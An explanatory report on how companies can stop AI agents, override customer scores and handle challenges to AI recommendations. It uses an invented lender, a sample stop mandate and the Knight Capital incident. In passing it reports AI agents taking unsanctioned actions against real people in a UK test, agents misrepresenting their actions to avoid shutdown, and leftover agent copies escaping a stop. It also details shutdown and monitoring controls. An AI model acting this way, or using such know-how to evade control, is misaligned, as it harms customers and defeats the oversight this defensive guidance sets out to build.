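# Stopping AI agents, overriding customer scores and contesting AI recommendations inside companies

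## The four powers and what each one needs to work

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who gets a loan, chase late payments and tell call-centre staff what to offer. When one of these systems goes wrong, somebody has to be able to step in, and this power usually takes one of four forms. Compliance staff, who check that the company obeys the law and its own rules and work apart from the units that earn revenue, can halt a system. Managers can override a model's score for a customer. Employees can dispute a recommendation that an AI tool makes to them or about them. Customers can demand that a person review a decision.

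Companies can easily write all four powers into a policy. The law firm DLA Piper says many such projects become fragile when a document keeps a person "in the loop" but the real workflow gives that person too little time, information and practical authority.

### Agents, scores and recommendations

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems, such as sending messages or changing accounts, with little or no approval of each step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber-security agencies in five countries, contrasts agents with generative AI, which produces text or images for people to use. An agent has its own permissions and tools and pursues a goal without continuous human intervention. Some agents create other agents to handle parts of the task.

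A customer score is a number that a model assigns to a customer or applicant to predict behaviour, such as default (failing to repay) or fraud. The score has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it. Lenders usually set a cut-off, the score at which the automatic result changes from decline to approve. A recommendation is an AI output that a person should consider before deciding, such as a prompt on an adviser's screen to offer a caller a payment holiday.

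These differences determine when a person can usefully intervene. The six agencies recommend human approval before a decision step, live monitoring and interruption while the task runs, and audit and reversal afterwards. An agent allows all three, but not equally well. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and nobody can undo the effect of a letter that has already frightened a customer. The agencies therefore want prior approval for actions that have a high impact or where a mistake would be serious, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. Control over other actions depends largely on interruption, but the agencies concede that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

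A score takes only a moment to calculate, so there is little chance to intervene during the calculation. A person can step in between the score and the letter to the applicant, or after the letter has gone out. If nobody has a real influence on the result, the company has made a solely automated decision, which has its own legal consequences. With a recommendation, the company may treat it as the default, and the employee may follow it out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. Both can reduce the room to intervene, which appears greatest with a recommendation because the employee has not yet acted.

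### An invented lender

A hypothetical consumer lender illustrates the differences. It receives 100,000 applications a year, and a model scores each one. Managers approve 1,500 of the 30,000 applications that score below the cut-off and decline 1,400 of the 70,000 that score at or above it.

Both groups are overrides, meaning an authorised person made a different decision from the one the score would give. A low-side override approves an applicant below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one who meets it. The invented lender's managers override 5% of low scores and 2% of high ones, which changes the decision for 2,900 applicants. Total approvals rise only from the 70,000 that the cut-off alone would have produced to 70,100, so a director who looked only at the total would conclude that managers rarely override the scores.

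The invented lender also runs an AI agent in collections, the department that recovers overdue debts, and gives its call-centre staff an AI tool that advises them during calls. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, report a survey in which 230 US banking professionals ranked debt collection first among the areas where AI could hurt customers, roughly ten points above lending decisions. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey and sells compliance products, and the ranking reflects bankers' opinions rather than actual harms. Duffus and May's reasoning is still plausible: people in arrears are often in distress and have the least disclosure and protection. The six cyber-security agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and contacting people about debts they cannot pay is hard to describe as either.

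### How the powers differ

| Power | Who uses it | What it acts on | When | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Compliance staff | A whole system | While the system runs | Halting the collections agent |
| Override | A manager with the right to decide the case | One case | Usually after the score and before the applicant hears | Approving an applicant below the cut-off |
| Staff challenge | An employee, who may lack the right to change the result | One output | Before or after anyone acts on it | Disputing the tool's advice on a call |
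| Customer challenge | The customer | A decision already made | After the decision | Asking for review of a declined loan |

Stop authority is the right to halt an AI system immediately, without the consent of the business unit that runs it. A stop affects every customer at once, including those for whom the system was working well. An override changes one result and leaves the system running.

Neither power can replace the other. Duffus and May point out that a model can repeat the same fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices the pattern, and a manager who corrects cases one at a time will not catch up. But halting the invented lender's scoring model to help one wrongly declined applicant would delay about 270 other applications for every day it stayed off. The EU's AI Act also separates the two powers. For systems it classes as high-risk, the official text on the European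 Commission's *Article 14* page lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output in one clause, and the ability to bring the system to a halt in a safe state in the next.

A challenge differs from both because the person making it may have no right to change anything. It is an employee's or customer's formal objection to an AI output, and the company must answer it. An adviser at the invented lender may be free to ignore a bad prompt during a call, but that solves the problem for only one caller. If she challenges the prompt, someone has to find out whether the tool is giving her colleagues the same advice.

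A customer's challenge should lead to human review, in which a person able to change the contested decision examines it afresh. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that are changed. This power depends on the customer having the knowledge and energy to ask for a review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of written submissions on AI policy, records the concern that some people lack the ability or resources to contest a decision that significantly affects them. According to the paper, an organisation also has to settle beforehand which decisions people can contest, who may contest them, who is accountable for them and what kind of review follows.

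### Six conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person supervising an AI system can reliably reduce its risks when four conditions are met. The person must have an available action that would avert the risk (causal power), know about the risk and the remedy (epistemic access), be able to choose the action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). The argument is conceptual, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, and they do not test it in an experiment.

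Companies can usefully break causal power into parts because different departments supply them. The board grants authority, engineers build the switch, and operations staff make sure the new result reaches the customer. Time and reprisal should also be treated separately because they tend to affect whether a sound policy works in practice. Each of the four powers therefore has six conditions: the person has the information, the formal authority, the technical means, the time and protection from reprisal, and the result takes effect.

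Information comes first because without it people have no grounds to disagree. A manager at the invented lender sees a score and the word "decline". She does not see that the model counted as still open a loan the applicant repaid two years ago, so she lets the result stand.

Formal authority means that the company's own rules let this person make this decision. Under the AI Act, companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). In practice, teams point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The invented lender has such a chart. But when its compliance officer finds the collections agent writing to people who have already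 paid, her role only allows her to "raise concerns" with the head of collections, whose bonus depends on the sums recovered.

Suppose the invented lender fixes that and gives her the right to stop the agent. She still needs the technical means, but the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the contract gives the lender no way to switch it off, and the vendor's support desk doesn't open until Monday. According to Duffus and May, banks generally obtain their AI from third parties, and the vendor often keeps the power to take a system offline. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options", and give a malfunctioning stop button as one example.

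Time is the condition that managers can remove without noticing. *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, Hogan Lovells' summary of Spanish regulatory guidance, lists having enough time to deal realistically with the automated decision among the conditions. At the invented lender, advisers have a target of six minutes a call, and the form for disputing a recommendation takes ten. Few advisers fill it in, so the monthly report shows almost no disputes, and management takes this as satisfaction with the tool.

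The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, advises that operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions, according to the summary in Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025). *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which a threat from another person takes away the overseer's control over their own actions. In companies, the pressure is usually milder. The invented lender cuts a manager's bonus whenever a customer she approved below the cut-off defaults, but nobody counts the good customers she might have turned away. After one bad quarter, she stops approving customers below the cut-off. Sterz and colleagues also worry that people who must file a report after each override may leave a result alone even when they doubt it.

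Finally, the reviewer's decision has to take effect. A reviewer at the invented lender reverses a decline on Tuesday. That night, a routine data update restores the model's original result, and on Thursday the customer receives a second refusal. Everyone involved did their job, and the review statistics will still count the reversal as a success.

For challenges, the conditions apply to both the person who objects and the person who answers. A customer can have every opportunity to complain and still reach a reviewer with no power to help. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), says that a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data.

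The six conditions largely leave out whether the person wants to act. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter whose duty to guard against unfairness conflicts with the duty to invite only the best candidates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in a blog post that New Business republished, advises companies to decide who can stop an agent before they connect it to real systems, and adds that those responsible should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Protection from reprisal removes a reason to keep quiet but doesn't give people a reason to speak up, so a company that has met all six conditions should still look at what its bonuses reward.

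The higher the stakes, the more fully a company must meet each condition. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. For example, a system that could wrongly refuse a loan needs stricter oversight than one that could send a badly worded reminder.

### Why a company might resist

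There are respectable reasons for not wanting any of this, and the plainest is cost. If we further assume that each of the invented lender's 2,900 overrides takes a manager twenty minutes, they use up about 970 hours a year, not counting the cases a manager examined and left alone. A stop also needs a fallback, a prepared way to carry on the work while the AI system is off. Duffus and May argue that if management will not disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it, the kill switch exists only on paper. They are right, but a fallback means paying for trained staff or a second system that will sit idle most of the year.

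Delay also hurts customers, since applicants have no loan while they wait for a manager's opinion. Inconsistency is more troubling, because two people with identical scores and circumstances can get different answers from different managers. A cut-off, whatever its faults, would give them both the same answer.

The most serious objection is that people may make the decisions worse. Sterz and colleagues report critics' argument that evidence is lacking that companies can reliably combine people and AI to do better than either alone. People accept wrong outputs because they trust the system too much, and they override accurate ones because they trust it too little or themselves too much. Companies also often buy such systems to improve on human judgement, then appoint the same people to supervise them. However, the review also cites cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. It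 describes a design in which the machine proposes a set of possible answers, decides alone if the set contains only one, and otherwise leaves the choice to a person. On certain tasks, accuracy was higher when people had to choose from the proposed set than when they could choose freely. These mixed results suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which cases reach a person and how much freedom the person has in deciding them.

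The objection applies most strongly to overrides and reviews, where one person's judgement replaces the model's in a single case. It is weaker against a stop, which responds to a fault in the whole system, though a needless stop is expensive. For the invented lender, the question is whether managers picked the right 1,500 applicants to approve and the right 1,400 to decline. The lender can check the approvals by seeing who repays, but it can't check the declines this way because it never lent to those applicants.

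## Deciding who may stop an AI agent and on what grounds

The hypothetical lender's compliance officer can currently only "raise concerns" about the collections agent. For her to do more, the lender has to decide who may stop the agent, whether that person needs anyone's agreement, what justifies a stop, whom to tell, and who may switch the agent back on. Duffus and May argue that a company has to settle these questions before an incident, and that committees with shared accountability tend to stall when speed matters most.

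Many US banks don't appear to have settled who may stop an AI agent and on what grounds. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, about 72% of the bankers named either kill-switch protocols or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. The share that named kill switches alone could be a good deal smaller. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products, so it has an interest in results that worry banks. Respondents were also naming their weakest area, which even a well-run bank has, so the figure doesn't show how many banks are poorly prepared.

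### Who should hold the power

The head of collections should be able to switch off a collections agent, because he knows what it should be doing and sees its results every day, but he should not be the only person who can. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, written for banks that the corporation supervises, warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. An agent that chases people who have already paid may even improve the month's figures, because some of them will pay again.

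The head of collections can't supply on his own what US bank regulators call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines this as critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can identify its limits and bring about changes. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. The FDIC explains that incentives are stronger when the challengers work separately from the people who build the model and when their pay supports the job. Competence means technical knowledge. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and backing from senior management, and the FDIC says control staff "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". A stop is the most complete restriction, so a compliance officer at a US bank could once have cited that sentence to justify one.

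She would now be pointing to a superseded document, because in April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced the 2011 text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept effective challenge and still want challengers to have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change, but they left out the sentence on control staff. They mention limits on a model's use, for example when a bank needs a model before it has finished validating it, but don't specify who may impose them.

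The new guidance is also weaker and narrower. The agencies describe it as unenforceable and promise not to criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to govern such systems through its own risk practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the invented lender were a US bank with an average loan of $10,000, it would lend about $700 million a year and probably fall well below that threshold. Its scoring model is the type of model the agencies had in mind, but the guidance doesn't cover its collections agent. The lender should still copy the 2011 sentence into its own policy.

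Security staff could also be given the authority to stop an agent. They often watch systems around the clock and know how to cut a connection. On 28 July 2026, the security team at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. The agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The team contained the incident quickly, within roughly an hour of discovering it, but that hour doesn't include the time between the agents' first action and the discovery. The team also had unusual network traffic to alert them. If the invented lender's agent sent a polite letter demanding a debt that the customer had repaid in March, there would be no such trace, and the agent would appear to the lender's security team to be working normally.

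Compliance staff are better placed to see what is wrong with the letter, and EU law already gives them a part in stopping automated trading. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality" (Article 12). Under Article 2, compliance staff must at all times have either direct access to that function or contact with the people who do. They must also have a general understanding of how the algorithms work and be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. Under Article 3, they need enough authority to challenge the staff responsible for the trading when it becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse. The FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, has a near-identical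 rule in its handbook for trading venues.

This is the closest legal precedent, but it gives compliance staff less power than the invented lender needs them to have. A firm can satisfy Article 2 by giving them the phone number of someone who can stop trading. They may challenge the traders, but the regulation does not give them the final decision on a halt. The lender's compliance officer needs both access to the stop control and the right to use it. If the lender copied the rule as it stands, she would have a direct line to someone who could still refuse.

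The broadest option is to let everyone stop the work, as US rules for offshore drilling do. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires operators to give all personnel the authority to stop work or decline a task when they see an imminent risk. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure it stops safely and in an orderly way. Operators must teach the procedure to all new personnel and review it at every safety meeting.

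They must also grant this authority "without fear of reprisal". A company should take this protection at least as seriously as the authority itself, since an employee who expects to be punished for ordering a stop won't order one. The regulation doesn't show how often junior workers halt an expensive rig, or what happens to their careers in the following year.

The drilling rule lets a very wide group of people stop work, but only on the very narrow ground of imminent risk, meaning a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. A worker who smells gas can judge that on the spot and may be the first to die if nobody acts. An adviser in the lender's call centre may be the first to hear from a customer who got a strange letter, but she can't tell from one call whether it was a single mistake or the first of many. It makes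 sense to let her stop the agent for a short list of grave faults that anyone would recognise, and to leave the doubtful cases to compliance staff, who can look at the other letters.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems stoppable (Article 14) and companies using those systems to assign people to oversee them (Article 26), but it doesn't specify which department should have either role. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The earlier date would apply to the invented lender's scoring model. Debt collection isn't on the list, so the lender's collections agent may be exempt from both duties unless it also assesses creditworthiness.

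### Whether one person is enough

A trading firm asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial supervision in the EU, whether it needed a single kill button for all its systems. ESMA replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that it did not, but that "a single decision of the investment firm" should be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, at once. ESMA lets the firm choose who makes that decision.

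Under the trading regulation, firms should also reduce their dependence on any single person or unit. Several people should have the power to stop an agent, so that the power isn't lost when one of them goes on holiday or resigns, but each should still be able to use it alone.

Some arithmetic shows why a second signature is a poor idea. Suppose the invented lender's agent sends 3,000 messages a day over ten hours, or 300 an hour. A fault makes one message in ten wrong, and each wrong message costs the lender $40 in complaints and compensation. The fault then costs $1,200 an hour. Keeping the agent off costs $200 an hour in staff time and late payments, whether or not there is a fault. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping pays when

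*p* × $1,200 > $200

so the compliance officer should stop the agent once she thinks the chance of a real fault is above one in six. Few colleagues will sign a document on those odds, and most will want to look into it first. Every hour they spend looking costs the lender more than an hour's stop would have cost, and the customers who received the letters bear harm that the $40 doesn't include.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives similar advice on naming people. Its *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), a May blog post republished by New Business, says companies should decide in advance who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors its behaviour, reviews incidents and has the right to stop it. At the invented lender, the head of collections could easily end up with all five responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic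 AI Systems* reports that the agency went further in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. For higher-risk activity, it now wants named responsibility for an agent's operations, real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. It also wants companies to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

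### What justifies a stop

If a policy allows people to stop an AI agent "where appropriate", they may argue about what that means when the agent needs to be stopped. In August, the NCSC advised companies to write down, before deployment, what an agent may do, what it must never do, and when it should stop and seek a person's approval, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest automating some of the response, so that the system cuts an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly.

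Red lines for the collections agent are fairly easy to write. It must not demand money from someone whose balance is zero, offer repayment terms that the lender hasn't approved, or threaten legal action. A single clear breach might be a slip that staff can correct for that customer, but five in a day suggest that something in the system has changed.

Numerical triggers need more thought, because chance alone will set off a badly chosen one. Suppose complaints about the agent normally arrive independently at a steady average of 12 a day, so that the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. If the lender stops the agent whenever a day's complaints reach 18, it will do so on about 6% of days, or about 23 times a year, even when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold to 24 reduces false alarms to about one every two years.

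The higher trigger is slower to catch small faults. A fault that raised the average from 12 complaints a day to 18 would reach the trigger of 24 on only about one day in ten, so the agent would run for about ten days on average and send some 30,000 messages before the trigger stopped it. No single threshold can catch small faults quickly without also stopping the agent when complaints rise by chance. This is the main reason to give compliance staff discretion on top of the fixed triggers. An officer who reads ten complaints and finds the same wrong sentence in each can then stop the agent before the count reaches 24.

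She should need only a reasonable suspicion of serious or spreading harm to stop the agent. Waiting for proof would take too long, and some of the evidence may be unreliable. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown. She should therefore read the letters customers received before relying on the agent's summary of its work.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires a company to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Many internal policies describe stopping a system as optional for staff. A lender would do well to follow the Act and use "must" for the most serious faults.

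### Whom to tell

Telling people that an agent has been stopped is different from asking their permission to stop it, and the order in which they hear matters. The staff who run the fallback need to hear first, because customers will keep calling. The head of collections should hear soon after, as a courtesy and because he may know the cause. The people who run connected systems are next. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, other agents gradually come to rely on a purchasing agent's outputs and trust its actions. If the invented lender's credit department uses the agent's notes on repayment promises in its own decisions, its staff need to know that no new notes are coming and that last week's may be wrong.

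The vendor has to know as well, and it should also keep the company informed. Duffus and May want contracts to require the vendor to notify the company promptly of incidents, warn it when changing the model, and flag complaints that point to trouble with the AI. Without these terms, the person with stop authority may be late to learn of a reason to use it.

Duffus and May also want one named person to explain the failure to the regulator. When a high-risk system presents a risk, Article 26 of the AI Act calls for notice to the provider or distributor and to the supervising authority without undue delay. It's better to give that task to someone other than the officer who ordered the stop, because she will be busy and may hesitate to order a stop if she knows that each one obliges her to write to the regulator.

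### Who may restart

Under the drilling rules, one person at each facility has "ultimate work authority" and decides when a stopped job resumes, even if another worker stopped it. Everyone on board must know at all times who that person is, including when the role passes to someone else. Work may resume only when that person determines that the imminent risk is absent or has passed, and the operator must record the decision in writing as soon as practicable (eCFR). Similarly, a person designated by senior management at an EU trading firm must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update, so a firm that rewrites a faulty algorithm needs that person's approval before using it again.

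Both regimes make restarting more formal than stopping, but neither requires two people to agree to a restart. The same arithmetic supports requiring it. Keeping the agent off costs the invented lender $200 an hour, so a three-hour check of the repair by a second person costs $600. Suppose a faulty restart would run for eight hours before anyone noticed. Catching it would prevent $1,200 an hour in harm, less the $200 an hour for keeping the agent off, for a net saving of $8,000. The check pays for itself if it catches a bad repair in more than about one restart in thirteen, and software repairs made in a hurry probably fail more often than that.

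Neither the head of collections nor the compliance officer should decide alone whether to restart the agent. The head of collections wants it back and will be inclined to believe that the problem is fixed, while the compliance officer loses nothing if it stays off and will be inclined to doubt it. The AI Act similarly requires at least two people to separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems before a company acts on it. Restarting an agent is also a decision to act, so a second person's agreement can be a condition for it too.

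A company can restart an agent with less autonomy than it had before. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to expand an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures. The invented lender could limit the agent to 300 messages on its first day back and have a person read each one before it goes out.

### Needless and political stops

The serious objection to making an agent easy to stop is that people will stop it for the wrong reasons. A compliance officer who argued against buying the agent and lost could switch it off to reopen the argument. Call-centre staff may stop it because they fear it will take their jobs. A manager might invent concerns to stop a rival's agent on the morning of a board presentation. Even honest stops do harm if there are too many, because colleagues no longer take them seriously.

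Stopping an agent can save money even when most of the stops turn out to be needless. Suppose the invented lender's staff stop the agent ten times in a year, for four hours each time, and eight of the stops are needless. The forty hours off cost $8,000, while the two justified stops avert $9,600 of harm. The lender comes out slightly ahead, even without counting the distress of people who would have received demands for money they didn't owe. If nine of the ten stops were needless, it would lose money.

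Political stops are harder to deal with, and requiring two signatures to restart the agent makes them worse. Someone who can stop the agent alone and then refuse to sign the restart can in effect veto the whole project. Requiring a second signature to stop the agent would remove the veto but also bring back the delay that lets faulty letters go out. It's better to have a named senior person decide, and give reasons, if the two signatories can't agree within a couple of days. The agent stays off until the disagreement is settled. A stop should never lapse automatically, since an agent stopped for a fault on Friday evening would then restart over the weekend even if nobody had fixed the fault.

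The lender should also say which concerns don't justify a stop. Whether to use AI in collections at all and how it affects jobs are legitimate questions, but they belong with the executives who approved the agent. Anyone who orders a stop should write down the reason within a day. This should discourage stops made without evidence, while adding little work for someone who has seen twenty bad letters. The lender should discipline people only for stops made in bad faith. If it punishes honest mistakes, it will deter most of the useful stops as well as the needless ones.

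### A stop mandate for the collections agent

The mandate below is for the invented lender, and its numbers come from the invented figures above. A real company would have to choose its own numbers.

1. This mandate covers the collections agent, any agents it creates and all messages waiting to go out.
2. The compliance officer, her two deputies and the security engineer on call may each stop the agent alone, at any hour and without anyone's consent. The head of collections may also stop it. He may not reverse another person's stop.
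3. Any employee may stop the agent if they believe it is threatening a customer or pressing someone who has said they are at risk of harm. With any other concern, they call the compliance officer or deputy on duty, who decides within 15 minutes.
4. Compliance staff must stop the agent if, in one day, it demands money from five people who owe nothing or draws 24 complaints. They must also stop it if it offers unapproved terms to more than one customer, or if nobody can explain what it is doing.
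5. Compliance staff may stop the agent whenever they reasonably suspect serious or spreading harm to customers. They don't need proof. Disagreement with the decision to use an agent is not a ground.
6. Whoever stops the agent tells the collections shift manager immediately, and the shift manager starts the fallback. Within an hour the shift manager tells the head of collections, the vendor and the owners of connected systems. The general counsel decides by the end of the next working day whether to notify a regulator.
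7. Whoever stops the agent records the reason within 24 hours. Five lines are enough.
8. The head of collections and the compliance officer must both sign the restart. They first need a written account of the cause, the repair and what the lender has done for the customers affected. If they disagree for two working days, the chief executive decides within one more and sends the reasons to the board. The agent stays off in the meantime.
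9. For the first day after a restart, the agent sends no more than 300 messages, and a person reads each one before it goes out.
10. Nobody loses pay, bonus or promotion for a stop made in good faith, including one that turns out to be needless. The lender lowers the collections department's targets in proportion to the hours the agent was off.
11. Every quarter the board receives a list of all stops, the reasons for them and the time each restart took.

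## Building a stop that works and testing it

The mandate gives the invented lender's compliance officer the right to stop the collections agent, but someone still has to build a control that does so. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC told companies in August to be ready to "pull the plug" on an agent, and added that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the underlying AI model.

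The NCSC wrote mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. The lender's agent is simpler, but it also consists of several programs, accounts and queues, and a stop has to deal with all of them.

### Reaching every copy

An agent combines an AI model with a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains. A company can run many copies of the same agent at once. Suppose the invented lender runs four copies that split the customers between them, and each can start a helper agent to look up a missing address. Stopping one copy leaves the other three running, plus any helpers.

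The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Companies are likely to skip the comparison. A test copy that a developer set up in March and forgot won't be on a list drawn up at launch, and it may still have a working key to the customer files.

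Staff should block new tasks before they shut down the agent's running copies. The collections agent starts work when a customer misses a payment or when a nightly schedule runs, and many systems automatically restart crashed programs. If staff shut down the copies first, new ones may replace them within seconds, or the schedule may restart the agent at six the next morning.

The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, the digital keys that let it into other systems. This is probably the most useful step because it also works on copies of the agent that nobody has found, which can't send mail without a key to the mail system. The NCSC counts open login sessions as credentials, so changing a password may not be enough. It advises giving each agent its own identity and keeping credentials as short-lived as possible. If the collections agent shared a login with call-centre staff, revoking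 it would also lock out the staff while customers were calling to complain.

Revoking a key has no effect if the system doesn't check the key again. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions that the organisation checked only at start-up, and an attacker uses them to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. The agencies want systems to verify an agent's identity and permission on every request.

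The last step is to cut the agent's network connections and its access to the model, in case a copy of the agent has found another way in. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants companies to deny network connections by default where possible and to separate the agent from the service that runs the model. A company that has done both has only a few connections to close in an emergency. Without the model, the agent can't choose its next step, although the harness may still finish a step already under way.

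### What a stop leaves behind

Suppose the agent instructs the invented lender's payment processor at 10:00 to collect a $300 instalment from a customer's bank account, and the compliance officer stops the agent at 10:01. Ending the agent's process does not recall the instruction, because it is already in another company's system, and that company has no reason to check whether the agent is still running.

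The lender's options depend on how far the instruction has gone. Staff can delete an instruction that is still in the lender's own outgoing queue. Once the processor has accepted it, they have to send a separate cancellation before the processor's deadline. After the money has moved, they can only refund it, and by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

The stop therefore needs a way to hold outgoing messages and payments that is separate from the agent. The hold is more useful if every message is delayed briefly before it goes out. The lender's agent sends five messages a minute, so a ten-minute delay lets staff catch the last 50, and late-payment reminders can wait that long without harm.

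Tasks that are half finished when the agent stops are harder to handle. When a customer agrees to a new repayment plan, the agent sets up the new collection and then cancels the old one. If the agent stops between the two steps, the customer pays twice. Engineers can sometimes make both steps succeed or fail together. Where they can't, the agent has to record each step as it goes, so a person can see what remains and finish the job.

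To preserve the records, staff also need to cut the agent's access first, then copy its working memory and logs, and only then wipe or rebuild anything. A technician who restarts the server straight away may erase the only evidence of why the agent wrote what it did. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. According to Turner, the NCSC wants companies to keep transcripts of what the agent did alongside network and access records, and to make the logs unalterable where possible.

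Repair should cover everyone the fault has affected since it began, which may have been weeks before anyone noticed. The lender has to refund payments it shouldn't have taken, correct the agent's notes in customer files and write to people who received false demands. If the credit department has used those notes to decline an application, a member of staff should review the decision.

While the agent is stopped, staff have to take over its urgent messages. Handling all 3,000 of its daily messages at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or 25 people working the agent's ten-hour day, but most reminders can wait until the next day. If one message in ten is urgent, such as a reply to somebody who has just lost a job, three trained people can handle the urgent messages. The lender has to decide in advance which messages are urgent, because staff who try to answer everything will fall behind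 on the urgent ones.

### Stopping, pausing and narrowing permissions

Instead of stopping the agent completely, staff can pause it, or take away some of its permissions and let it carry on with the rest.

| | Full stop | Pause | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff do | End every copy and revoke its access | Freeze the tasks but keep the agent's memory and access | Remove the right to take certain actions |
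| Work that continues | The fallback only | The fallback, if the pause is long | Everything the agent may still do |
| When it fits | Nobody knows the cause, or the harm is serious | Staff need a few minutes to check something | The fault is confined to one kind of action |
| Main danger | Half-finished tasks and a sudden loss of service | The agent resumes with out-of-date information | The fault is wider than staff thought |

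A pause is quick to reverse, but an agent that resumes with the old balance will still treat a customer who paid during a two-hour pause as a debtor. A paused agent also keeps its credentials, so pausing is a poor response when the agent may have been hacked.

Restricting what an agent can do keeps more of the service running than stopping it entirely. A lender, for example, could remove its agent's permission to send messages but let it keep drafting them for a person to check. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends designing agents for "graceful degradation", so that they keep some functions when others fail. Restricting an agent works only if staff have correctly identified which function is at fault.

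The main argument for these milder measures is that a full stop can itself cause an incident. Suppose the collections agent has promised a hundred customers in hardship that it will suspend their payments before tomorrow's collection. If the compliance officer stops the agent this afternoon, the lender will take money from all of them in the morning. She could instead leave it running with narrower permissions that still let it suspend those payments.

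A tested fallback answers much of this objection. If staff get a list of the agent's open promises as soon as it stops, they can suspend the hundred payments themselves, and if they have practised, they will know how long that takes. The fallback can't recover a promise the agent never recorded, and the work can overwhelm staff if the agent stops on the busiest day of the month. Even so, a full stop is the better default when nobody knows what is wrong, because both alternatives require staff to diagnose the problem correctly under pressure.

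### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, left a faulty system running while its staff looked for the cause, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The software was conventional trading code with no AI. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

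In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order router, the system that sends customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a setting that activated it. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count, and it hadn't retested the rest.

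On 1 August, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned the router and an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. In the roughly 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

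Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits that Knight had set, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight could automatically shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups but had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. Its technicians tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

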